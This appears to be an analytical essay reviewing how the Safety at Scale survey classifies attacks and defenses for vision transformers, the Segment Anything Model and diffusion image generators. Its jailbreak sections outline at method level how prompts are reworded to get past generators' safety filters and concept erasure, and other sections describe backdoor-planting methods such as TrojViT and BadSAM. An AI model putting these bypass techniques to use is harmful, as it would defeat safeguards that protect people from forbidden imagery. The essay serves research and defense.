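# Attacks and defenses for vision and diffusion models in the Safety at Scale survey

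## How the survey sorts attacks and defenses

*Safety at Scale*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), surveys attacks on large AI models and the defenses researchers have proposed. It covers six families of systems. Vision foundation models are large image models that developers train once and reuse for many tasks, and diffusion models generate pictures. The other four families are language models, two kinds of models that combine images with text, and agents. An attacker who targets a model that reads pictures usually wants it to make a mistake, such as labeling a dog as a bus. If the model generates pictures, the attacker may want a wrong image, a forbidden one, or a copy of someone's photograph from the training data.

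A survey like this largely sorts hundreds of papers under headings. Whether a missing heading indicates a gap in the research depends on how the survey sorts those papers.

### Authors, versions and counts

Xingjun Ma, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, led the work. According to *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026), a Chinese news article about AI systems that design their successors, Ma also holds a post at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and now studies how to make such self-improvement safe.

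*Safety at Scale* first went online on 2 February 2025, with 45 authors and the subtitle "A Comprehensive Survey of Large Model Safety". Ma and colleagues published it in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* on 15 September 2025. The published version is 216 pages long and has 48 authors, 13 of them at Fudan, and its subtitle is "Large Model and Agent Safety". A sixth preprint version followed in April 2026.

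Sources give three different totals for the number of papers in the survey. Version 4, from June 2025, gives 390 technical papers, a later text gives 574, and the online record of version 6 gives 706. The first two totals count the research papers that the authors had sorted at different dates. The 706 matches the length of the reference list in the text that gives 574. That list also includes papers introducing models and image datasets, one or two company blog posts, and a 1993 history of a matrix technique, so 574 is the better measure of how many papers the authors reviewed.

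Ma and colleagues searched for papers by keyword, filtered the results by hand, and sorted the remaining papers by type of model, then by type of attack or defense, then by category and subcategory. SneakyPrompt, a program that rewrites a blocked prompt until an image generator accepts it, is classified under diffusion models, jailbreak attack, black-box, "target external defenses", because it targets the filters around the generator. ESD, which retrains a generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, is classified under diffusion models, jailbreak defense, concept erasure, fine-tuning.

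The survey often sorts attacks by how much of the model the attacker can access. A white-box attacker sees the whole model and can compute exactly how a small change to the input changes the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, including refusals. A gray-box attacker sees part of the model. In the diffusion chapter, that part is usually the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Attackers can often see it because many generators use a frozen, publicly available text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

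Safety at Scale does not apply this rule everywhere. It sorts backdoor attacks on diffusion models by how the attacker plants the backdoor, and most of those on Vision Transformers by the kind of trigger. It lists "universal" attacks on the Segment Anything Model as black-box attacks, although "universal" means that one perturbation works across many inputs, regardless of what the attacker knew. A reader who wants a list of every attack that works without access to the model's weights would have to compile it by hand.

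The survey also leaves out success rates; for each method, its tables give only the year, category, subcategory, target models and datasets. Ma and colleagues object that the usual measure, attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim), doesn't capture how severe a failure is or how well the model withstands other attacks. The objection is fair, but without any success rates, an attack that occasionally fools one old model gets a single row, just like one that reliably defeats several current models.

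### The models under attack

A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and handles them roughly as a language model handles words. In the standard setup, the picture is 224 pixels on a side and each patch is 16, which makes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The model turns the 768 numbers in each patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colors) into a vector, or token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Each of its many layers then applies attention, which computes a weight for every pair of patches and rebuilds each token as a weighted mixture of all of them. An attacker who controls a single patch can therefore influence the tokens for the other 195, and several attacks in the vision chapter exploit this.

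The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user points to. It has three parts. An image encoder, which is a ViT, converts the picture into an internal representation. A prompt encoder does the same for the user's click or box. A mask decoder, a small two-layer network, combines the two and draws the outline. Ma and colleagues warn that a weakness in one part can spread to the others. The image encoder doesn't use the prompt, so an attacker who corrupts the encoder's output can spoil the outline wherever the user later clicks.

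Diffusion models need a little mathematics, because most of the attacks and defenses in that chapter act on one of the terms below. Training begins with a clean image $x_0$. The training program mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, lightly at early steps and heavily at late ones:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so that by the last step almost nothing of the image survives. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, an encoding $c$ of the caption. Its job is to guess the noise. The noise-prediction loss is the average squared error of that guess:

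$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it until an image is left. Stable Diffusion, the open model researchers use for most of this work, runs this process on a compressed version of the picture, then decodes the result.

The prompt steers the process through $c$, which the text encoder produces. In the common method, classifier-free guidance, the model guesses twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

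$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

To erase a concept, a defender can train the model to move against the bracketed difference, away from the concept. To find out whether a photograph was in the training data, someone can check whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. An attacker with access to only the text encoder can search for a harmless-looking prompt whose $c$ is close to that of a forbidden prompt.

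### Where one type of attack ends and another begins

Most attacks can be sorted by what the attacker changes and what the attacker wants. In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes an input, usually slightly, to make a trained model err. In a jailbreak, the attacker also uses the input, but to get content that the model's safeguards should prevent. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small sticker in a photo or an odd character in a prompt.

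In three further types of attack, the attacker seeks information rather than damage. Membership inference determines whether a given item was in the training data, data extraction recovers training items, and model extraction recovers the model's parameters or architecture.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a rival survey, draw one of these lines formally. Put slightly more simply than they do, a poisoner adds a malicious set $D_{adv}$ to the clean data $D_{clean}$ and lets ordinary training do the rest:

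$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{train}(\theta;\, D_{clean} \cup D_{adv})$$

A poisoner chooses $D_{adv}$ so that the resulting parameters $\theta^*$ serve the attacker's purpose, while a jailbreaker searches over prompts and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. In principle, an investigator can settle an awkward case by asking whether the weights would have been different without the attacker.

Some attacks fit more than one category. For example, an attacker can add captioned pictures to a training set so that a special word in a prompt later produces a particular image, which is both data poisoning and a backdoor. The survey's diffusion chapter classifies such attacks as backdoors and treats data poisoning as one way to plant them. Wang and Luan instead treat poisoning as the broad class and backdoors as its targeted form. The survey's arrangement seems better for diffusion models and ViTs, because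 an attacker can also plant a backdoor without any bad training data, by controlling the training procedure or editing a few bits of the finished weights. Poisoning doesn't always involve a backdoor either, since an attacker may only want to make the model worse overall, which needs no trigger.

In the survey, an altered prompt is an adversarial attack if it makes the generator draw the wrong thing, as when a misspelling in a request for a cat yields a car. If the altered wording gets a nude image past a filter, it is a jailbreak. Both can use the same technique, including the optimization that finds the wording. The difference depends on a rule the operator sets, so the same prompt could change category when the operator changes the rule. Adversarial attacks can also cause harm. One swaps ordinary letters for lookalikes from other scripts, such as Arabic or Hangul, and the pictures drift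 toward cultural stereotypes. Ma and colleagues reasonably count it as adversarial, since it breaks through no safeguard.

AnyDoor, an attack on models that process both images and text, falls on the border between backdoors and adversarial attacks. It uses a single image perturbation to set up a response to a later text trigger, without changing the training data. Ma and colleagues call it a test-time backdoor and add that it can also be seen as a universal adversarial attack. Only the second description fits if a backdoor has to be planted in the model.

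The survey treats similar techniques as attacks in one chapter and defenses in another, which affects any tally of the two. UnSeg adds faint noise to photographs so that segmentation models cannot learn from them. Ma and colleagues list it as a poisoning attack on SAM, while noting that its purpose is benign. The diffusion chapter lists similar methods, which protect artists and people in photographs, as intellectual property protection.

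### Threats without a matching defense

The table below shows the threats for each of the three kinds of model. "Attacks only" means that Ma and colleagues have a category for the attack but none for a defense against it. Version 4 and the later text have the same five gaps of this kind. The numbers in the diffusion column are counts of the methods in the later text's summary tables.

| Threat | ViT | SAM | Diffusion model |
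|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Attacks and defenses | Attacks and defenses | **Attacks only** (14) |
| Backdoor or poisoning | Attacks and defenses | **Attacks only** | Attacks (12) and defenses (8) |
| Jailbreak | No category | No category | Attacks (14) and defenses (29) |
| Membership inference | No category | No category | **Attacks only** (17) |
| Data extraction | No category | No category | **Attacks only** (4) |
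| Model extraction | No category | No category | **Attacks only** (1) |

The gaps in defenses differ in size. The missing defense for SAM would only have to address one published backdoor attack, BadSAM, because the only other entry in that cell, UnSeg, is protective. The gap for membership inference looks much larger, with 17 attacks listed and no category for defenses.

Even there, a category missing from the survey does not necessarily mean that the research is missing. In their discussion of data extraction, Ma and colleagues cite four papers on how diffusion models memorize training images, and three of them have the word "mitigating" in their titles. The survey cites these papers to explain why extraction works but does not list them as defenses, so at least part of this gap comes from how the survey sorts papers. The gap for adversarial prompts may be partly due to weak incentives,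 since a user who gets a car instead of a cat will usually just try again, and few people will build a defense against that. The blank cells for ViT and SAM show only that the survey has no such heading, and it may still be possible to run a membership test on an image classifier.

Across all six model families, about 60 percent of the papers concern attacks and 40 percent defenses. This ratio is weak evidence that defenders are behind, because it depends on how methods are classified. The diffusion tables list 62 attack methods and 37 defenses, close to the overall ratio, but the survey puts 23 methods for protecting intellectual property in a separate class. Counting those as defenses would bring the total to 60. For jailbreaks alone, defenses outnumber attacks by two to one, but that doesn't mean jailbreaks are under control.

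Paper counts mostly reflect what researchers find convenient to study. All 29 jailbreak defenses list Stable Diffusion, which is free to download and easy to modify, among their test models, and only two list any other model. Attack papers are also arguably easier to produce, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to consider everything an attacker might try next. The 17 papers on membership inference may all measure the same weakness, which is that models slightly overfit their training images. The counts also don't show how dangerous an attack is, which depends on factors such as how much access it requires, how often it succeeds on deployed systems, and how bad the result is. Extracting a private photograph from a model is surely worse than establishing that the photograph was in the training set, but extraction has four entries and membership inference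 has 17.

### Other ways to sort the same threats

Sorting by model suits a reader who is responsible for one type of model. A company that runs an image generator can find its threats together in the diffusion chapter, including those that exist only because of how diffusion models work. But this arrangement obscures connections between chapters. The vision chapter covers DiffPure, a defense for ViTs that adds noise to a suspicious image and then uses a diffusion model to clean it. DIFF2, an attack that plants a backdoor in this kind of cleaning, appears in the diffusion chapter, where someone reading about DiffPure has no reason to look for it.

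Wang and Luan, whose survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, sort attacks into four classes by the direction of influence between data and models: data to data (removing a watermark from an image), data to model (poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks), model to data (membership inference and data extraction), and model to model (model extraction).

Wang and Luan's scheme makes it much easier to see how one attack can help another. They cite work showing that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and a 2021 result that reduces data extraction to membership inference by generating many candidates and testing which of them were in the training set. A stolen copy of a model can help an attacker recover training data or craft adversarial inputs for the original. One attack can also hinder another, as in their example of a backdoor that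 makes a model harder to steal. Their scheme also treats watermark removal as a threat in its own right, while Ma and colleagues mention it at the end of a passage on protecting generated images.

Wang and Luan apply these categories loosely, though. They count a jailbreak as data acting on a model, even though the model stays unchanged in their own formula. By that logic, an adversarial image shown to a ViT should go in the same class. Yet they discuss adversarial examples under data acting on data, and only to say that they won't emphasize them because other surveys already cover them. That choice is defensible for their purposes, but it makes their scheme of little use for the attacks that take up much of Ma's vision chapter.

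A third option, drawn from information theory, treats the whole system as a communication channel with signal, noise, capacity and bandwidth. An adversarial disturbance would count as noise. A defender can suppress the noise, strengthen the signal inside the model, or narrow the channel by restricting what information may flow and what the system may do with it. This scheme says less about particular techniques and more about where a safeguard sits. Ma's category of jailbreak defense groups together safeguards that sit in different places, such as erasing a concept from a generator's weights and checking prompts before they reach the generator. An attacker who finds new words for an erased concept has defeated the erasure but not the prompt check.

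## Attacks on vision foundation models and the defenses against them

The survey's vision chapter covers Vision Transformers (ViTs) and the Segment Anything Model. Most attacks on either model alter an image. ViTs are older, and researchers have proposed a wider range of defenses for them.

### Adversarial attacks on Vision Transformers

Ma and colleagues sort white-box attacks on ViTs by the part of the model they exploit. Patch attacks concentrate the changes in one or a few patches. Position embedding attacks disturb the encoding of the patches' positions. Attention attacks cause the model to give too much weight to the attacker's patch when it processes the other patches. The categories overlap, since a patch attack may also work by drawing attention.

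An attacker without access to the model's internals can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts a picture on a similar, freely available model and then tries it on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many versions of a picture and learns from its answers. PAR, for example, starts with a picture noisy enough that the model gets it wrong, then removes the noise patch by patch for as long as the answer stays wrong.

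*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much damage an attack can do by changing one patch. Several earlier studies had found ViTs harder to fool than convolutional networks, an older type of image model that analyzes a picture through small filters, each covering a few neighboring pixels. Fu and colleagues suspected that ViTs looked strong because researchers had designed most attacks for convolutional networks. Those attacks typically spread faint changes over the whole picture. Fu and colleagues instead changed pixels by any amount, but only inside a single patch, which covers about 0.5 percent (1/196) of the picture.

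Let $X$ be the picture as a list of patches, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the classification loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The attacker looks for a patch $p$ and a change $E$ that solve

$$\max_{p,\,E}\; J(X + \mathbb{1}_p \odot E,\; y)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_p$ discards every change outside patch $p$. To choose the patch, the program adds up how much attention each patch receives in the model's fifth layer and takes the highest total. It then adjusts the pixels over 250 steps to raise the classification loss and pull more attention toward the patch.

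These two aims can conflict, so the program removes any part of the attention step that would lower the classification loss. With this correction, the largest ViT in the study labeled 19 percent of the pictures correctly. When Fu and colleagues simply added the two aims together, it labeled 63 percent correctly, so the attack was much weaker. When they dropped the attention aim, it labeled 22 percent correctly, which suggests that most of the attack's strength comes from ordinary optimization of one patch.

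The table compares DeiT-S, a small ViT, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. Both classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, into 1,000 classes. The figures show robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model labels correctly under attack.

| Change to the picture | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, no limit on each pixel | 6.25% | 24.00% |
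| Two patches, no limit on each pixel | 0.20% | 6.65% |
| One patch, each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of the brightness range | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one patch | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the picture | 3.57% | 0.16% |

The attacks in the last two rows change the same number of pixels but give opposite rankings. The ViT does worse when strong changes are concentrated in one patch, probably because attention carries them to every other patch at once. The convolutional network does worse when the changes are scattered. The gap under the one-patch attack also shrinks for larger models, to 19 percent for DeiT-B against 23 percent for ResNet-152. Fu and colleagues therefore disproved the idea that ViTs are always more robust, without showing that they are always weaker. Switching to a convolutional network would be a poor defense because two altered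 patches defeat both.

### Four families of defense

Adversarial training, the standard defense, trains the model on attacked pictures. In its usual form it solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le r} J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss of the model $f_\theta$ without changing any pixel by more than $r$. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The inner search takes several passes through the model for every training picture, so the method requires several times as much computation as ordinary training.

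Adversarial training also gives narrow protection. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) cites results for a ResNet-50 trained against small changes to pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, its accuracy was 49 percent against that kind of attack but only 5 percent when the attacker slightly warped the picture instead.

Detection methods look for signs of tampering without changing the model. ViTGuard, for example, hides some patches of an image, reconstructs them from the rest, and compares the model's internal responses to the original and reconstructed images. Detection helps only if the operator has a good way to handle a suspicious image, such as passing it to a person. Robust architectures change how the model processes patches. SATA merges some tokens after attention based on how similar they are to their neighbors, and it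 needs no retraining.

Purification cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues, adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. It adds the noise by the same formula as diffusion training but stops at an early step. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures move closer together as the noise increases. Too much noise also erases the object, so they went only 10 percent of the way to pure noise for CIFAR-10 and 15 percent for ImageNet.

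DiffPure appeared to be more robust than adversarial training. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.64 percent accuracy, compared with 65.24 percent for the best comparable adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, DeiT-S reached 43.18 percent robust accuracy with DiffPure, compared with 35.50 percent with adversarial training.

These figures are reliable only if the attacks used to measure them are strong. An adaptive attack, which takes the defense into account, needs the gradient of the whole process, including dozens of denoising steps. Storing all those steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes every run different. Nie and colleagues saved memory by computing the gradient with a second equation, and they averaged over 20 random runs.

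*DiffAttack* (2023) introduced a stronger attack that cut the CIFAR-10 figure from 70.64 to 46.88 percent. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, recommended more reliable ways to test such defenses. *ADBM* (2024) still found the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient.

DiffPure still helps a lot, since an undefended classifier usually falls to about zero accuracy at this strength. But 46.88 percent is well below the 65.24 percent for adversarial training, so DiffPure's lead on CIFAR-10 seems to have come from weak testing. There was a hint of this in the original paper, where accuracy under attack fell to 39.86 percent when Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one. They concluded, correctly, that randomness protects the classifier, but some of that protection may only reflect how hard the gradient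 is to compute, which a better attack can overcome.

DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. Some newer purifiers in the survey address this, including OSCP, which works in a single step.

### Backdoors in Vision Transformers

Ma and colleagues divide backdoor attacks on ViTs into patch-level, token-level, multi-trigger and data-free attacks. Multi-trigger attacks plant several triggers in one model. Data-free attacks, such as DBIA, use substitute images because the attacker doesn't have the original training data.

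TrojViT is a patch-level attack that plants a backdoor in a model that has already been trained. The attacker ranks the patches by importance to decide where to put the trigger, then optimizes the trigger to concentrate the model's attention on it. The attacker also flips a small number of bits in the stored weights so that the trigger leads to a chosen label. Because the backdoor is added after training, inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

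The survey describes a defense by Doan and colleagues that randomly drops or shuffles a picture's patches before the model adds positional encodings. They found that this affects accuracy on clean pictures differently from the success of a backdoor. This is probably because objects are more redundant than triggers. A dog may cover dozens of patches, and a ViT can often recognize it with some of them missing. If a trigger fits in one patch and the defender drops half the patches at random, the trigger disappears half the time. A label that keeps changing over repeated trials is therefore suspicious. Shuffling should help against a faint pattern blended over the whole picture if the pattern depends on its pieces staying in order.

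By the same reasoning, a trigger that repeats a small mark in every patch should survive both dropping and shuffling, and an overall color tint might too. SWARM, a token-level attack, turns its backdoor on and off with an extra "switch token", and rearranging the image's patches would not remove that token. An attacker who knows about the defense could also train the backdoor on shuffled images.

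The survey's other defense category, image blocking, uses the model's attention to find the trigger and cover it up. This suits triggers like TrojViT's, which work by attracting attention, but it would probably miss one that doesn't stand out in the attention map.

### Attacks on the Segment Anything Model

An attack that spoils SAM's outline for one click may fail for another. *Attack-SAM* (2023) tested this by altering a picture to attack one click, then trying other clicks on the same picture. It also varied the number of clicks used to create the alteration.

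The white-box attacks in the survey are designed to work no matter what the user clicks. Shen and colleagues optimize the altered picture against a grid of clicks. Croce and colleagues ignore the clicks and distort the output of the image encoder, which every outline depends on. The black-box attacks include universal attacks, such as DarkSAM, and transfer attacks crafted on other models.

Users can also draw a box around an object, and attacks designed for clicks often fail against boxes. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an attack for both. They switched off the channels of the encoder's output one at a time and measured how much the outline changed. They then chose channels among the five most important for both clicks and boxes, and altered the picture to push those channels toward their negative values.

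They measured the damage by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. An attack counted as successful only if the overlap with SAM's original outline fell below 0.5 for both a click and a box. With changes of up to 16/255, the new attack succeeded on 75.6 percent of pictures from SA-1B, SAM's own training set, compared with 44.5 percent for an attack designed for boxes and 3.3 percent for one designed for clicks. Against SAM 2, SAM's successor, the new attack succeeded 36.9 percent of the time.

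### Defending SAM, and poisoning it

The survey describes two adversarial defenses for SAM, although it still calls ASAM the only one in a leftover sentence. ASAM, a form of adversarial training, uses Stable Diffusion to make realistic adversarial versions of images without obvious noise. A second network, ControlNet, keeps the objects aligned with their original outlines. ASAM then fine-tunes SAM on the resulting images.

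Long and colleagues' defense, Robust SAM, changes far less of the model. They take the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder and factor their weights as

$$W = U P V^{T}$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain fixed directions and the diagonal matrix $P$ determines how strongly each one counts. They train only $P$, which has 512 values, out of about 94 million parameters in the model. The training pictures are adversarial examples paired with the correct outlines.

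Long and colleagues report an improvement of at least 15 percent in mIoU under attack, and their detailed results show gains of 20 to 30 points. Against their own attack on SA-1B, mIoU rose from 8.1 to 36.0 percent, so the average outline was still poor. The defense also lowered mIoU on clean pictures from SA-1B, from 94.0 to 74.0 percent with box prompts and slightly with clicks. On two other datasets, mIoU with clicks improved. The main results don't include an attack recomputed against the defended model, so the gains could shrink under one, as DiffPure's did.

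Users often adapt SAM to a special task by adding a few small layers, and the BadSAM attack hides a backdoor in those layers. Someone who downloads an adapted version from a stranger is therefore at risk even if the original SAM is clean.

Researchers call pictures with protective noise like UnSeg's "unlearnable examples". Adversarial training looks for noise that raises the loss, while unlearnable examples use noise that lowers it:

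$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le r} J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

A model trained on pictures with added protective noise can reach a low loss by relying on the noise, so it learns little about the objects and performs badly on ordinary photographs. UnSeg uses a pre-trained SAM to train one noise generator for many kinds of pictures, and its developers tested it on ten datasets. Owners have to add the noise before anyone copies the picture, and it cannot affect a model that has already learned from a clean copy. A company might also remove the noise with a purifier such as DiffPure.

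### Whether ViT and SAM can stand for the whole class

Safety at Scale treats ViTs and SAM as the whole class of vision foundation models, which makes sense architecturally because most such models are ViTs or contain one. But many of the ViT papers study a single classifier, whereas companies often build several products on one shared model. DINOv2, for example, is a ViT that turns images into general-purpose features, and developers add a small head to it for each task.

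Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack those shared features without knowing what the head does. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of a picture and $\mu$ the average over many pictures, the attacker starts from an original $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_{x}\; \cos\big(f(x)-\mu,\; f(x_0)-\mu\big)$$

while keeping $x$ visually close to $x_0$. With the small version of DINOv2, accuracy at classifying pictures fell from 96.3 to 0.1 percent, and mIoU for outlining objects fell from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack aimed only at outlining objects was slightly better at that, reaching 9.2, but it left classification at 40.6 percent. Similar attacks on other DINOv2 models ruined image search, and Pulfer and colleagues also spoiled captions from a vision-language model and outlines from SAM.

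The survey covers the technique, since Croce's attack on SAM's encoder uses much the same idea, but its organization does little to show the risk shared by systems built on the same features. A company that secures its classifier may overlook the search tool that uses those features.

The risk that an attack on a public model also works on fine-tuned versions depends on how much developers change the model. Pulfer and colleagues crafted attacks on the original DINOv2 and tried them on fine-tuned versions. Accuracy under attack was 10.4 percent after LoRA, which saves compute by training only small added matrices, and 92.4 percent after full fine-tuning. The attacks also transferred unreliably between foundation models, and resizing or flipping the picture weakens them.

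### How practical the defenses are

Ma and colleagues say that researchers test attacks on ViTs with a wide range of datasets but defenses with only a few, and they infer that defenses struggle to generalize. Their table doesn't support this well. Only 2 of the 17 adversarial attacks list more than one dataset, compared with 9 of the 13 defenses. Taken together, the attacks do cover more varied data, including photographs of food and GLUE, a set of language tasks. But testing a defense on only a few datasets doesn't show that it would fail on others. The survey is more convincing when it says that backdoor defenses target particular kinds of trigger, as Doan's defense does.

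The survey also calls for defenses that work across many models, need no access to a model's internals, take little compute to run and adapt to new attacks. None of the four defenses below meets all these criteria.

| Defense | Works across models | Needs no access to internals | Cheap | Copes with new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes, but each model needs its own training | No | No | Poorly |
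| DiffPure | Yes | Yes | No | Well with unfamiliar types, less well with adaptive attacks |
| Dropping or shuffling patches | ViTs only | Mostly | Fairly | Only if the trigger is fragile |
| Robust SAM | Tested only on SAM | No | Yes | Not tested on attacks adapted to it |

The criteria aren't equally important for everyone. A company that trained its own model has the weights, so it has no reason to avoid a defense that uses them. A defense that takes little compute and works everywhere could be a bad choice if attackers can easily get around it.

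I would put resistance to an attacker who knows the defense above all four.

Ma and colleagues do call for adversarial testing elsewhere in the survey, and such tests are getting easier to run. They cite AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents read papers on defenses, study the code and write attacks to break the defenses. Researchers could use such agents to test a new defense before publishing it, but attackers could also use them to break it after publication.

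## Making diffusion models produce wrong or unsafe images

Attackers usually target an image generator through the prompt. The prompt is an adversarial attack if it is meant to produce a wrong image, or a jailbreak if it is meant to produce a forbidden one. An attacker who can tamper with the model or its training data may plant a backdoor instead.

### Adversarial prompts

Safety at Scale sorts these attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with full access can use ATM, which replaces or adds words in the prompt until the requested subject disappears from the image. In a gray-box attack, the attacker needs only the public CLIP text encoder, and edits the prompt until its encoding is far from the original or close to that of another subject.

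The survey sorts most black-box attacks by how much of the prompt they change. Character-level attacks use typos and lookalike letters, which can alter the picture. Word-level attacks can use a nonsense string to produce pictures of birds, because CLIP places the string near the names of birds. Sentence-level attacks rewrite most of the prompt. RIATIG, for example, uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts that produce a picture of something other than what a reader would expect.

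These attacks work because prompts that are similar in the text encoder's representation may not seem similar to a human reader, and vice versa. Jailbreakers exploit the same mismatch, since a filter that looks for forbidden words will miss a string that has meaning only in CLIP's encoding.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they target

Ma and colleagues distinguish internal safeguards, which developers train into the model, from external filters, which check the prompt or the finished image. A filter leaves the model able to generate the forbidden image, so the attacker only has to get past the check. An attacker facing an internal safeguard has to find some ability that the training failed to remove.

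White-box attacks showed that safeguarded models can often still produce unsafe images. P4D looks for prompts that make a safeguarded model predict the same noise as an unprotected one, and UnlearnDiffAtk uses an unsafe target image to guide its search. Other white-box work showed that attackers can work out which concepts a secret filter blocks. Gray-box attacks such as Ring-A-Bell showed that attackers can learn a lot from the public text encoder alone, because the difference between its encodings of opposite prompts indicates where an unsafe concept lies.

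Black-box attacks mostly target the filters of commercial services and need only the outputs. SneakyPrompt learns from whether a prompt gets past the filter and how well the image matches the intended content. Other attacks use a language model to reword prompts. SurrogatePrompt produced harmful images at scale with Midjourney, a commercial generator.

The 29 jailbreak defenses listed in the survey offer little help to a company that relies on filters. Of these, 24 erase concepts from the model's weights, and the other five intervene while the model is running. Only Ethical-Lens screens both the prompt and the finished image.

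### Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Seventeen of the 24 erasure methods fine-tune the model. Some, such as AC, steer the unwanted concept toward a harmless "anchor", so that a request for Grumpy Cat yields an ordinary cat. Others only push the model away from the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, the best known of these.

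The goal was a safeguard that would still work after the model's weights were released. The first Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, but users could easily switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model. Retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the new model still produced nudity.

ESD aims for a model that generates an image $x$ with probability

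$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the original model, $\theta$ the edited one, $c$ the concept and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. The more an image looks like $c$ to the original model, the less likely the edited model is to produce it. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule gives a target for the noise prediction:

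$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference in brackets, but here the formula subtracts it. Suppose that for one number in the noise, the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$, so the edited model learns to shift its prediction 0.3 away from the concept, as far as the original shifted toward it.

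The method needs only the concept's name, not pictures. In each of 1,000 training steps, the model being trained produces a partly denoised image, a frozen copy of the original model computes the target, and the program adjusts the weights.

The effect of ESD depends heavily on which weights it changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoising network. This suits removing an artist's style, because the erasure should affect only prompts that name the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers, so it works even when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove nudity, which Stable Diffusion may generate even when no one requests it.

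"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tests its method, ESD, on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 and 134 from ESD-u. In a separate test of erasing artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12.

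The erasure also damaged other content. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 percent. Accuracy is how often an image classifier recognizes what the prompt asked for. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one per model, average accuracy fell from 78.2 percent to 12.6 percent on the erased object and to 63.2 percent on the other nine. Accuracy on churches was still 54.2 percent after they were erased, because the model sometimes only stopped drawing the crosses.

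### Closed-form edits, pruning and steering

UCE, the best-known closed-form method, skips the training. It replaces the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values for cross-attention. If $W_0$ is one of the old matrices, the new one, $W$, minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

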